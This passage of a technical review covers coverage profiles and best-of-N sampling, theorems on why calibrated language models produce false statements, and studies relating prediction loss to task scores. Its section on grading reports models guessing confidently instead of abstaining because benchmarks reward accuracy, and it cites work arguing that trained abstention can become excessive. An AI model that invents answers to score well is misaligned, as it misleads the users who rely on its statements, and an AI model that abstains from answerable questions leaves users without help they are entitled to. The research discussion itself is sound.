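Suppose we draw a prompt $x$ and then a response $y$ to it from the reference. The coverage profile at $N$ is the probability that the model makes $y$ at least $N$ times less probable than the reference does. Despite its name, the profile measures how often coverage fails, so lower is better.

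Chen and colleagues prove that the profile largely determines how well best-of-N works. Suppose the reference consists of good responses to some task, with scores between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, then $2M\ln(1/\delta)$ samples are enough to bring the average score within $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\delta$ of the reference's. For $M = 20$ and $\delta = 0.01$, 185 samples are enough. Conversely, for any $N$, the average score of best-of-N falls short of the reference's by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$ under some scoring rule. Because this second result concerns the least favourable scoring rule, the model may do better on a particular task, for instance by finding correct responses that the reference seldom contains.

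Two models with the same average loss can have very different coverage. Suppose model A's log-probability is 2 nats below the data's on every good answer. Model B matches the data on 80% of good answers and falls 10 nats short on the other 20%, so the mean gap is 2 nats for both models.

A gap of 2 nats means that A makes each answer about 7 times less probable than it is in the data. B makes the answers it misses about 22,000 times less probable. With 20 samples the threshold is $\ln 20$, about 3 nats, so A has no coverage failures and B has them on 20% of answers. If an answer has a probability of one half in the data, A will produce it within 20 samples about 75% of the time. If that answer is one B misses, B's chance of producing it within 20 samples is about 1 in 2,200.

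B is the better model when users draw only 5 samples. The threshold is then 1.6 nats, and A fails on every answer while B fails on 20%. Someone choosing between the two would need to know how many samples users will draw, which the average loss does not take into account.

### Why summed loss grows with length

The average gap puts some limit on coverage failures. If $K$ is the model's average gap over whole responses (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data), then $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most $K/\ln(N/e)$. Reducing the failure rate to $\delta$ would take roughly $e^{K/\delta}$ samples under this bound.

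This estimate becomes absurdly large for long responses, because $K$ adds up the gaps at all the tokens. A gap of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. For a failure rate of 10%, the formula then gives $e^{100}$ samples, a number with 44 digits. Best-of-N works with far fewer, so the summed gap must greatly overstate the problem.

The mean gap keeps growing even after a response is too unlikely to be found by sampling. Suppose a model predicts perfectly on 99% of prompts and loses half a nat per token on the other 1%. If responses are 100 tokens long, it falls 50 nats short on the hard prompts, and the mean gap is 0.5 nats. If they are 1,000 tokens long, it falls 500 nats short, and the mean gap is 5 nats. With 100 samples, the coverage failure is 1% in both cases, because a response that is 50 nats short is already out of reach. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case,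 in which a rare response is missing from the training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives that response zero probability, which makes the gap infinite, but the coverage failure is no larger than the response's true probability, which is tiny.

They saw the same pattern in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers of nodes between start and finish. Most of the graphs were easy, and a few per cent were too hard to learn from the examples available. At the end of training, the gap was proportional to the length of the path, while the coverage profile was the same at all three lengths.

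Their main theorem concerns the model that has the lowest loss on $n$ training responses. Up to constant factors,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\ln N}+C_{\text{coarse}}.$$

Both terms reflect how many distinguishable models the training could have chosen from, one at a fine resolution and the other at a coarse one, and both shrink as $n$ grows. Response length does not appear explicitly, but it can still affect them through the number of models. For one simple family of models, Chen and colleagues replace response length with a measure of how many tokens in a response are uncertain.

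The proof uses the fact that when a model makes a training response at least $N$ times less probable than the true distribution does, its log loss on that response is at least $\ln N$ nats higher. A model that did this on a large share of responses would lose more than it could plausibly regain by luck on the others. The true distribution would then have a lower training loss, so training would not have produced that model. The argument depends on how many responses the model underestimates this much, not on how badly it underestimates them, so the result doesn't depend on response length. Next-token prediction therefore tends to produce good coverage even though coverage isn't part of the training objective, which is what the paper's title refers to.

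In practice, training takes many small steps, each based on a few examples, and doesn't find the model with exactly the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues prove that with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest such method, coverage can get worse as length increases, even in a simple family of models. Scaling the steps to limit their size removes the problem. They suspect, but have not proved, that Adam, a widely used training method that also rescales its steps, has a similar benefit.

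### When lower loss comes with worse coverage

In another graph experiment by Chen and colleagues, coverage got worse while the loss was still improving. Each prompt listed the connections in a graph with eight intermediate layers. In two layers the path could go through either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered node, which gave four valid paths, but the training data contained only one of them for each graph. In 90% of graphs that path took odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers, and in the other 10% it did the opposite. A calculation on half the graph's nodes would have determined which rule applied, but it was too hard for the model to learn.

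The model first trained on an equal mixture of graphs with the first rule, graphs with the opposite rule and graphs with randomly chosen valid paths. It then trained on the 90/10 mixture. During this second stage, its gap from the data kept falling, but its coverage improved and then worsened.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can't tell which rule applies and gives each of the two candidate paths a probability of one half. Its gap is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If it moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the gap drops to 0.33 nats because it is right more often on the common graphs, but the probability of the correct path on the rare graphs falls to one tenth. With $N = 5$, the earlier model has no coverage failures, and the later one fails on 10% of graphs. The harm depends on the number of samples, since ten or twenty would often still find the rare path in this simplified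 case.

Developers usually pick the saved version of a model with the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament to find a version for which no other version assigns $N$ times as much probability to many of the responses. In the graph experiment, the versions chosen this way did better at best-of-N.

In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in a second graph task and then tried to fix it in a full-size language model. Four of the five authors had also worked on the coverage principle, so this is not an independent check. Computing the coverage profile requires the true probability of a response in the data, which nobody knows outside artificial tasks. The researchers therefore used pass@K, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $K$ attempts. In their graph task, ordinary fine-tuning produced the lowest loss and the best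 pass@1, but a worse pass@8 than three methods that stopped training on responses the model had already learned.

They applied one of these methods to OLMo-3 7B, an open model, skipping the responses whose loss had already fallen the most. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, pass@16 rose from 74.7% to 78.8% while pass@1 fell from 53.0% to 51.4%. On several other tests both scores rose, and on OMEGA-500, a set of mathematics problems, neither changed much. So the conflict occurs in at least one practical setting, but not in all of them. All these experiments involve fine-tuning on example answers, so they provide less evidence about pretraining, where the text is far more varied.

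### Are good answers in the training data?

The coverage theorem compares a model with its training data, and the data may contain few good answers. Chen and colleagues assume that it contains enough. They also give a rule for what happens when good answers are scarce. Write $\pi_D$ for the data and $\pi_T$ for the good answers to a task. Then for any factor $M$ of at least 2,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{N}(\pi_T\|\hat\pi)\le M\cdot\mathrm{Cov}_{N/M}(\pi_D\|\hat\pi)+\mathrm{Cov}_{M}(\pi_T\|\pi_D).$$

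Suppose that 10% of the responses in the data are correct, so that $M$ is 10 and the last term is zero. If the model fails to cover 0.5% of the data at a budget of 20 samples, it could fail on up to 5% of correct answers at a budget of 200. If only one response in 10,000 is correct, the budget and the possible failure rate are both multiplied by 10,000, which leaves no guarantee. $M$ therefore measures the mismatch between web text and users' requests, because it has to be larger when good answers are rarer in web text. Mid-training and instruction tuning can help by making good answers more common in the data.

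The assumption is harder to interpret for an answer that nobody has written yet, such as a new proof. In the theory, $\pi_D$ is an idealised source that produced the collected text. Such a source might give the proof some probability as a new combination of familiar steps, but there is no way to measure how much. Chen and colleagues also note that many tasks don't require covering exact responses. Thousands of different solutions can end in the same number, and the probability of reaching that number may be far higher than that of any one solution.

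The theory also assumes that the training text consists of prompts paired with responses, and that the mix of prompts is the same in training and in use. These assumptions fit instruction tuning better than pretraining. If the two mixes differed, that would add another penalty, much as $\gamma$ does in the classification theorem.

Experiments on later training support the idea that the starting probabilities matter. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work in which researchers varied the pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning then strengthened different behaviours. According to the paper, this suggests that the same later training can have different results depending on what pretraining made available.

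Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned a reward, Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it, and neither did models that the researchers had first trained to avoid the quotation. But when partial matches also earned some reward, models could learn a behaviour they had almost never produced before. Coverage is therefore a practical requirement for training with all-or-nothing rewards, but not for reinforcement learning in general. Partial rewards can't help best-of-N in this way, because it never changes the model.

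Best-of-N always samples from the same base model, but reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether good initial coverage survives this change. How far such training can go beyond the base model's abilities is a separate, disputed question.

### Can the model represent the data?

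The coverage theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. The proof needs this assumption because it compares the trained model with the true distribution, which it treats as one of the models that training could have chosen. No one expects a finite transformer to match the distribution of all web text exactly.

When no available model matches the data exactly, the one with the lowest loss can be the wrong one. If B in the earlier example fell 9 nats short on the answers it misses instead of 10, its mean gap would be 1.8 nats, while A's would still be 2. Training would then select B, although only A covers every answer at 20 samples. Chen and colleagues prove that more data does not always help. They construct a choice between two models, one of which stays close to the data on every response, and show that training selects the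 other at least a quarter of the time, regardless of the number of examples.

The 90/10 graph experiment is a practical case of this. The model couldn't learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart, so better predictions for one kind meant worse predictions for the other, and the loss favoured the common kind. The result is consistent with the theorem and shows what can go wrong when its assumption fails. For model families with a mathematical property called convexity, which transformers lack, Chen and colleagues prove that training gives coverage nearly as good as that of the family's closest approximation to the data, even if that approximation is imperfect.

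## Mathematical results on why a good predictor makes false statements

The coverage results concern whether a model gives good answers enough probability, but they don't limit how much probability it gives to false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

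Plausible false statements like these are usually called "hallucinations". The paper argues that a model trained to predict text will produce them even if its training text contains no errors. It extends a theorem that two of its authors, Kalai and Vempala, proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024).

In the earlier paper's example of how prediction and truth can conflict, a post says that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named café last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if a model writes whole posts like this by itself, nearly all of them will be false, because far more such lunches are possible than actually happened.

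### Sorting valid statements from false ones

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing statements and sorting them as valid or false. They take a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $V$ and false texts $E$, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then construct a sorting test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from $E$.

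Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. If that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false texts, the text counts as valid. Otherwise it counts as false. Let $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ be the share of test items that this rule gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the probability that the model writes a false text when it generates freely. Then

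$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\big|\hat p(T)-p(T)\big|.$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold, and $p$ is the distribution the training text came from. So $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces a text from $T$ and how often such a text occurs under $p$.

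The factor of two comes from the two ways the rule can fail. It can accept a false text, which means the model writes that text with probability above $1/|E|$. The same text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$.

The rule can also reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the source, and so 15% of the test. If $\delta$ is small, about 30% of what the model writes also falls below the threshold. Hardly any of that can be valid, because there are only $|V|$ valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore false, which is again about twice the 15% of the test that the rule gets wrong this way.

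Suppose the only question asks for the birthday of a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With $\delta$ at zero and the correct date as the only valid reply, the bound is $1-1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

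A model may sort badly because it is the wrong kind of model for the task, not only because it lacks facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word first and correctly counted one.

For yes-or-no questions, $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and the inequality is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound, which doesn't need $\delta$, for multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. They apply it to old models that predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time when both cases are equally common.

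### Calibration, and the models that escape

The bound matters only if $\delta$ is small, and training on prediction loss tends to make it small. Suppose texts in $T$ make up 70% of the source but only 60% of what the model writes. Multiplying the model's probabilities for all of $T$ by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this change has magnitude $\delta$. If no such change can lower the loss, $\delta$ is zero.

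This is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. Calibration doesn't imply skill. For example, a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has $\delta=0$ but is almost always wrong.

Some models never make a false statement, which is consistent with the inequality. One such model always answers "I don't know". If the source contains that reply 1% of the time, the model writes it 99 percentage points too often, so $\delta$ is 0.99 and the bound falls to zero. Another model recites a random document from its training text. If 20% of new documents from the source would not be in that text, the model writes documents from the training text 100% of the time and the source does so 80% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the bound again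 falls to zero. Both models are very poor predictors, since they give zero probability to most or all new text.

A perfect copy of the source would also make no errors, but would need an impossible amount of training text. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't be both calibrated and free of false statements if it can't tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that false statements are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered from a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else would make none. Post-training also often makes a model less calibrated.

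Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent false statements. A calibrated model will abstain about as often as the training text does for that kind of question, but the people who wrote the text abstained when they lacked a fact, and the model may lack different facts.

### Facts that appear once

The inequality gives a number only if we know how many facts the training text leaves out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate this from the text itself. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala applied this method to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule or pattern could reveal.

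The later version adds questions and abstentions. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let $s$ be the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by $N$. For each question $c$ there is one correct answer, chosen at random, and a set $E_c$ of wrong ones. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

$$\text{err}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

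Suppose the training text gives birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then $s$ is 20%. The second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5, so a calibrated base model must be wrong on at least 18% of birthday questions, if people come up in the questions as often as in the training text. With only a million mentions and the same $s$, the third term grows to 12 points and the minimum error rate drops to about 8%. The 20% is the paper's illustration, not a measurement of a real training set.

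The once-seen birthdays serve only to estimate how often a question will be about someone whose birthday the model never saw. The model may remember all the once-seen birthdays correctly. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that remembers everything it has seen and picks a random date when it answers about anyone else. Its error rate is at most about $s$, so no general theorem could guarantee a much higher error rate than this theorem does.

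The result explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear many times in the training data. It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented references to books and articles, since most real publications appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models' limited capacity may cause the invented references.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. Every training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. An increase was predicted, but this one is only about half of what the once-seen term alone would give. Miscalibration also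 rose in these models, which lowers the bound.

They then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false output by up to 40%, without lowering accuracy in their fine-tuning experiments on short biographies. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. A model can therefore produce fewer false statements while becoming worse at predicting its source. This is direct evidence of a mismatch between the training objective and truthful output, though it comes from small, artificial collections of facts.

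### The result isn't about predicting one word at a time

The proof by Kalai and colleagues holds regardless of the order in which a model produces words, so they reject left-to-right writing as the basic explanation for false statements. A model that has begun a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" does have to continue with some date, but they point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

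The token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so training on next tokens and training on whole documents have the same objective. The errors come from fitting a distribution of text from a limited sample. The same inequality would apply to a diffusion language model that fitted the same text equally well.

This leaves out limits on computation. A real transformer may start a sentence that has no true ending, because working out the ending first would take too much computation. Such sentences would add errors beyond the bound.

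### Grading that rewards guessing

The second half of the argument is about why false statements survive post-training, which is partly meant to remove them. Most tests mark each answer right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong, so a model with any confidence above zero in an answer scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. If it is 30% confident, for example, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0.

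Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. A correct answer receives 1 point, "I don't know" receives 0, and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Under this rule, a guess has a positive average score exactly when the model's confidence is above $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and an answer given at 30% confidence scores $0.3-0.7\times3=-1.8$ on average.

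| Stated threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score at 30% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalising errors is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. The proposal is new mainly in telling the model the penalty and in changing the leading benchmarks this way, instead of adding more tests for hallucination. The team reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give an abstention fewer points than a fair answer with factual errors.

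*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the argument, adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher. With one point for each correct answer and a one-point penalty for each error, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

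They also tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. With a penalty of 1 stated in the question, the remedy raised every model's score.

This evidence supports using penalties more clearly than announcing them. The remedy also raised all four scores when the same penalty was applied but not announced. Announcing the penalty mattered more when it was zero, since a model could then choose the better of its two answers and never abstain. Stating a threshold also did not make the models behave as intended. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

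No one has measured how much of the problem is due to grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work, grants that evaluations don't directly cause false statements. It claims that developers choose data, methods and models by their scores on these evaluations. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing models developed under different grading rules, which the experiments don't do.

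Grading has changed a little. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which adds 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for an error. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than plain accuracy, but object that a fixed confidence threshold of 50% won't suit every use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Their own scheme relies on a stated threshold, and they acknowledge that users seldom give one when they ask a question. The scheme also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

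### Lookup tools and trained abstention

A model need not rely on memory. Kalai and Vempala recommended looking facts up in a database, even one built only from the training text, to prevent errors on facts that the text contains. Web search can also supply facts that were missing from training. When a model can look facts up, the once-seen rate of the training text no longer determines how often the whole system is wrong.

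The 2025 paper replies that search sometimes finds nothing, as with an unpublished birthday, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess in those cases. This reply defends the argument about grading but concedes that the birthday bound describes a base model working alone.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that teaching a model to say "I don't know" hides its errors without correcting them, and can make it abstain too much. They attribute the errors to the uneven frequency of facts. If a text mentions a thousand times that brand A's shoes are red and once that brand B's are blue, a model may just learn that shoes are red.

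Their evidence shows that models often have a correct answer available but rank a false one above it. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, the base model Qwen3-8B answered 16% correctly, although the right answer was among its most probable candidates for 37%. Further training on true answers raised accuracy to 39%. A method that also lowered the probability of the model's top false answers raised it to 49%.

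These errors add to those in the birthday theorem, which would remain even if the model remembered every fact perfectly. The method needs a correct answer for each fact it trains on, so it can't replace abstention when nobody has supplied one. The SimpleQA results also suggest that a model can abstain without losing the facts it has learned. When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction.

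### Is false output inevitable for every model?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion, that no computable model can be free of hallucination. Its main proof lists all models and all questions in order, then defines the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

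The disagreement is largely about definitions. This proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues treat as a valid reply. The proof also uses correct answers constructed so that the models fail, and it doesn't estimate how often a model will be wrong on questions that people ask. It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which doesn't rule out a model that abstains when it can't.

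### Do the assumptions fit real training text?

The sorting inequality assumes little beyond error-free training text, and errors in the text would probably lead to more false statements. The once-seen result assumes much more. It requires that training examples are independent draws, that each contains one fact, and that questions come up in the same proportions in training and in use. Real web text contains copied pages, though developers try to remove them, and users don't ask about people in proportion to how often web pages mention them.

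It also assumes that the training text gives no clue to a missing fact. That is nearly true of birthdays, but many facts are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala note that a model might learn the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day and so make fewer false statements about lunches. For facts like these, the once-seen rate overstates how many errors are unavoidable.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, address this weakness. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and nearly all are false, a model has almost no chance of making a discovery, meaning a new true statement. They assume instead that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a moderate chance of being true. A model will then produce about one false candidate for every discovery if that chance is one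 half, and about nine if it is one in ten.

They varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training sets for two tasks, proposing chemical formulas with given properties and proposing changes to DNA sequences. They then counted how many outputs exactly matched results published after the models' original training data ended. In both model families they tried, a larger share of these facts led to more correct discoveries. The probability that a calibrated model assigns to unseen statements therefore lets it produce new true statements as well as false ones, and training that removed all of that probability would remove both.

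## Measurements of prediction loss against task performance

To measure how closely prediction loss is correlated with task performance, researchers train many models, compute each one's loss on text it has not seen, test it on tasks, and plot the task scores against the loss. A theorem can show that better prediction should help with other tasks, but not how strong the correlation is in the models people build.

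If models that predict better also perform tasks better, a plot of their task scores against their prediction loss follows a curve. Developers could train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate how well a large model would do before paying to train it. Such a plot doesn't prove that lower loss causes better scores, because a larger model or a longer training run changes both. The most informative studies therefore change one thing at a time.

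### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three large collections of text. They measured loss on unseen text from one of these, C4, which consists of English web pages, and they measured the average error over 17 tasks. For models trained on the same text, the average error followed the curve

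$$\mathrm{Err}(L)=\epsilon-k\,e^{-\gamma L},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants that the researchers fit to the results. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error drops.

They fitted the curve to six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, then used it to predict the errors of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The six smaller models together took about a twentieth of the larger model's computation. The table gives the difference between the predicted and actual error as a percentage of the actual error.

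| Task | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on C4 | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.94 |
| OpenBookQA | 8.44 | 16.80 | 1.92 |
| LAMBADA | 14.39 | 15.01 | 16.55 |
| ARC Easy | 5.21 | 28.96 | 26.06 |
| HellaSwag | 25.73 | 79.58 | 81.96 |

The average is easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks can cancel underestimates on others. The 0.05% figure was probably also lucky, since leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised it to 10.64%.

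Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This removed the tasks that only larger models can do, which are the most likely to show sudden improvement. They report that their results for the average still hold when they include tasks near chance.

### Changing the training text moves the curve

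Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which choices in training affect the relation. They used more than 6,000 saved versions of models and compared groups that differed in one respect, such as the training text, the tokenizer, the design or the size. Their measure of task performance was the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question. In general it followed the curve

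$$L_{\text{task}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{task}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on unseen text, the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that models with that training text can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants.

Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the design moved it slightly, and changing the model size, the length of text a model reads at once, or the usual training settings made almost no difference. The table compares six models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has a different design that carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far. The losses are averages over five collections of text and five tests.

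| Training text | Design | Loss on unseen text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4, general web pages | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, mixed sources | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 predicted unseen text equally well on average, but their average losses on correct test answers differed by 0.74. Most of that difference came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, where the loss was 2.24 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.33 for the C4 model. On HellaSwag, the C4 model did slightly better. The models trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on unseen text but did much worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Changing the model's design instead of its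 training text changed the average test loss by at most 0.16.

A lower loss on the correct answer doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because the wrong options may become more probable too. One Mamba model followed the smooth curve on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, but never did better than random guessing.

Even when the training text is fixed, a lower loss can improve some task scores much more than others. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens and had them also predict text from copies with some tokens masked. In their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 and improved six of eight task scores. The gain was 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but only 2.2 on SciQ, a set of science questions. The BoolQ gain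 is hard to interpret because a model can raise its score just by giving the more common answer more often.

### Why many single tasks do not follow a smooth curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined all 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the other 28 jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, varied too much to follow a curve, showed no trend, or got worse.

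The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and one set of fairly small models, many of which could barely do the harder tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with another team's on ten tasks that both teams had used. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the other team's models only because those models' losses covered too narrow a range. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved smoothly in the other team's. The two teams had set up that test differently, and Gadre and colleagues had offered fewer answer choices. So some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests.

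Comparisons between training texts also depended on which unseen text the researchers used to measure loss. When they used C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve of HellaSwag score against loss. When they used code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, the RedPajama models looked better at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models looked better at the same loss on code.

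Both comparisons used the same task scores and differed only in the loss on the horizontal axis. A likely reason for the different results is that C4 contains very little code. A model trained on it predicts code badly even if it handles English well, so a C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code will usually be better at English.

A task score can depend on loss and still be hard to predict, so these findings do not necessarily conflict with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model trained on a certain text scores 30% on a task at a loss of 3.2, 25% at 3.0 and 45% at 2.8. Anyone who knows the loss of one of these models then knows its score, but someone who had seen only the first two results would not have expected the third.

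Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on this weaker relation. They hold that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even on tasks where the curve is irregular. A new design that reaches every loss with less computation therefore reaches every ability with less, and a developer can compare designs by loss without predicting any task score. They add that the relation does not hold when the training text changes, so loss is a poor guide to choosing that text.

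As a check, they compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through it. They trained 1,151 models with one placement and 384 with the other. On several tasks that small models can do, such as ARC Easy, both groups fell on the same curve. These models had at most 134 million parameters, and the team treats the relation as an assumption that researchers should keep checking. The evidence is good for ordinary designs at small and moderate sizes, but none of these studies tested the relation on models as large as those behind the leading assistants.

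Predictions based on a model's size have another source of error, because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found no regular relation between size and loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but they found an accurate one when they tried 256.

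Developers choosing a training text can measure the probability a model gives to correct answers on the tasks they care about. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a project that compared 25 training texts in this way. These measures made results on five tests, including MMLU and two coding tests, more than 80% predictable from models that used 0.01% of the full computation. The coverage profile may also predict performance on tasks where a model can make many attempts.

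### Equal loss, different results after further training

Two models that give the same probabilities to every text will respond the same way to any prompt. They may still represent the text differently internally, which can matter when someone trains them further or builds a classifier on those representations.

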